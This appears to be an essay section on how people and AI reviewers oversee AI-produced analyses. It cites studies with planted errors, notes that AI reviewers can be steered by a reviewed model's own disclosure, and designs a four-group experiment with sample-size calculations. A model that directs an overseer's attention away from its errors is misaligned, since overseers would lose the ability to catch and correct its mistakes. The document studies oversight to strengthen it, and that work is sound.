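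An AI's explanation can mislead even a careful reader, as it did one analyst in the study by Gu and colleagues. The AI had to count how many products bought in November were later returned, but it counted the units returned instead of the distinct products. The analyst looked through the original data and used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. Because the explanation repeated the misreading that caused the error, the result matched the analyst's expectation, and the analyst accepted it.

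### AI reviewers

The overseer may also be another AI model. In at least one setting, it would not have to catch many errors to match human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

Researchers now test AI reviewers in much the same way. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes an audit with 145 planted errors. One error changes the speed-up in a paper's abstract to 2.5 times, while the results still give 2.25. Other errors reverse a conclusion or strengthen a claim beyond what the results support. A reviewer can find many of these errors by comparing one passage with another. An outdated prevalence figure might not contradict anything else in the report, so a model that did well on such tests could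 still miss it.

None of these tests appears to have given the reviewer a ranked list of assumptions. AI reviewers may also be too easy to steer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark that plants errors in research papers, found that AI review systems often failed to resist deliberate manipulation. The model under review writes the disclosure, so an AI overseer that reads it before checking the analysis might look only where that model directs it. An easy precaution would be to have the overseer list its own concerns before reading the disclosure.

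AI reviewers would be useful for piloting an experiment because they could show which planted errors are trivially easy or impossible to find. They couldn't replace human participants, because the explanations that Hong and Roth tested helped model judges far more than they helped people.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a set of explicit analyses that each end in a recommendation, with errors planted in some of them. Researchers would assign reviewers at random to one of four groups:

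| Group | What reviewers see with the analysis |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing else |
| Generic caveats | True but general warnings, as long as the rankings |
| Accurate ranking | The three assumptions that matter most according to reruns, with their switching values |
| Wrong ranking | Three assumptions that hardly matter, in the same format |

The generic caveats control for the possibility that any extra text might make reviewers more suspicious. If reviewers do no better with the accurate ranking than with the caveats, naming the right assumptions has added nothing. The wrong ranking is included to measure how much harm a bad disclosure does, which matters because Pawar and colleagues found that models' own disclosures often omit influential factors. The researchers would have to tell participants about the wrong rankings afterwards.

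Every planted error should be large enough to reverse the recommendation, but only some should involve assumptions that the accurate ranking lists. For the health agency's estimate, one version could use a prevalence from an outdated survey, which the ranking would list. Another could leave out treatment by patients' own doctors, and a third could contain a coding error. If reviewers with the accurate ranking find fewer omissions and coding errors than reviewers with no disclosure, the ranking has drawn their attention away from errors it doesn't list.

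The main outcomes would be detection, false alarms and time. Reviewers should get credit for detecting an error only if they describe it well enough for somebody to fix it. Measuring false alarms requires giving reviewers some sound analyses too. If a disclosure raised detection from 30% to 45% but also raised the share of sound analyses that reviewers rejected from 10% to 25%, it might only have made them more suspicious. Time matters because overseers have little of it. If every analysis contains one error, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors at ten minutes per analysis finds 1.8 an hour, while one who catches 45% at 20 minutes per analysis finds only 1.35.

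The researchers could also record which cells each reviewer opens, and ask the reviewers afterwards whether the key assumption was right. If reviewers opened the prevalence cell but accepted the figure, they needed better evidence about prevalence. If they never opened it, the disclosure didn't get their attention.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For detection rates p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number per group is

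n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

If each person reviews one analysis with a planted error, a study needs about 163 people per group, or 652 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 45% in the share who catch the error, at the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers compare each kind of disclosure with no disclosure, and correct for making three comparisons, they need about 217 people per group.

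The study would need fewer people if each person reviewed several analyses, but the reduction would not be proportional, because a good reviewer tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, four reviews provide as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.5 independent ones, and 66 people per group would be enough for a single comparison. The researchers should still use many different analyses, since a result from only four might depend on the particular errors in them.

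The results would also show how accurate a model's disclosures need to be before they are worth showing to anyone. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors with no disclosure, 45% with an accurate ranking and 20% with a wrong one. If a model's rankings are accurate a fraction q of the time and wrong otherwise, reviewers who use them catch

45q + 20(1 − q) per cent

of errors. This exceeds 30% only when q is above 40%. If a wrong ranking cut detection to 5%, q would have to be above 62.5%. A developer could measure q by rerunning explicit analyses, and withhold the disclosures until the model clears the threshold.
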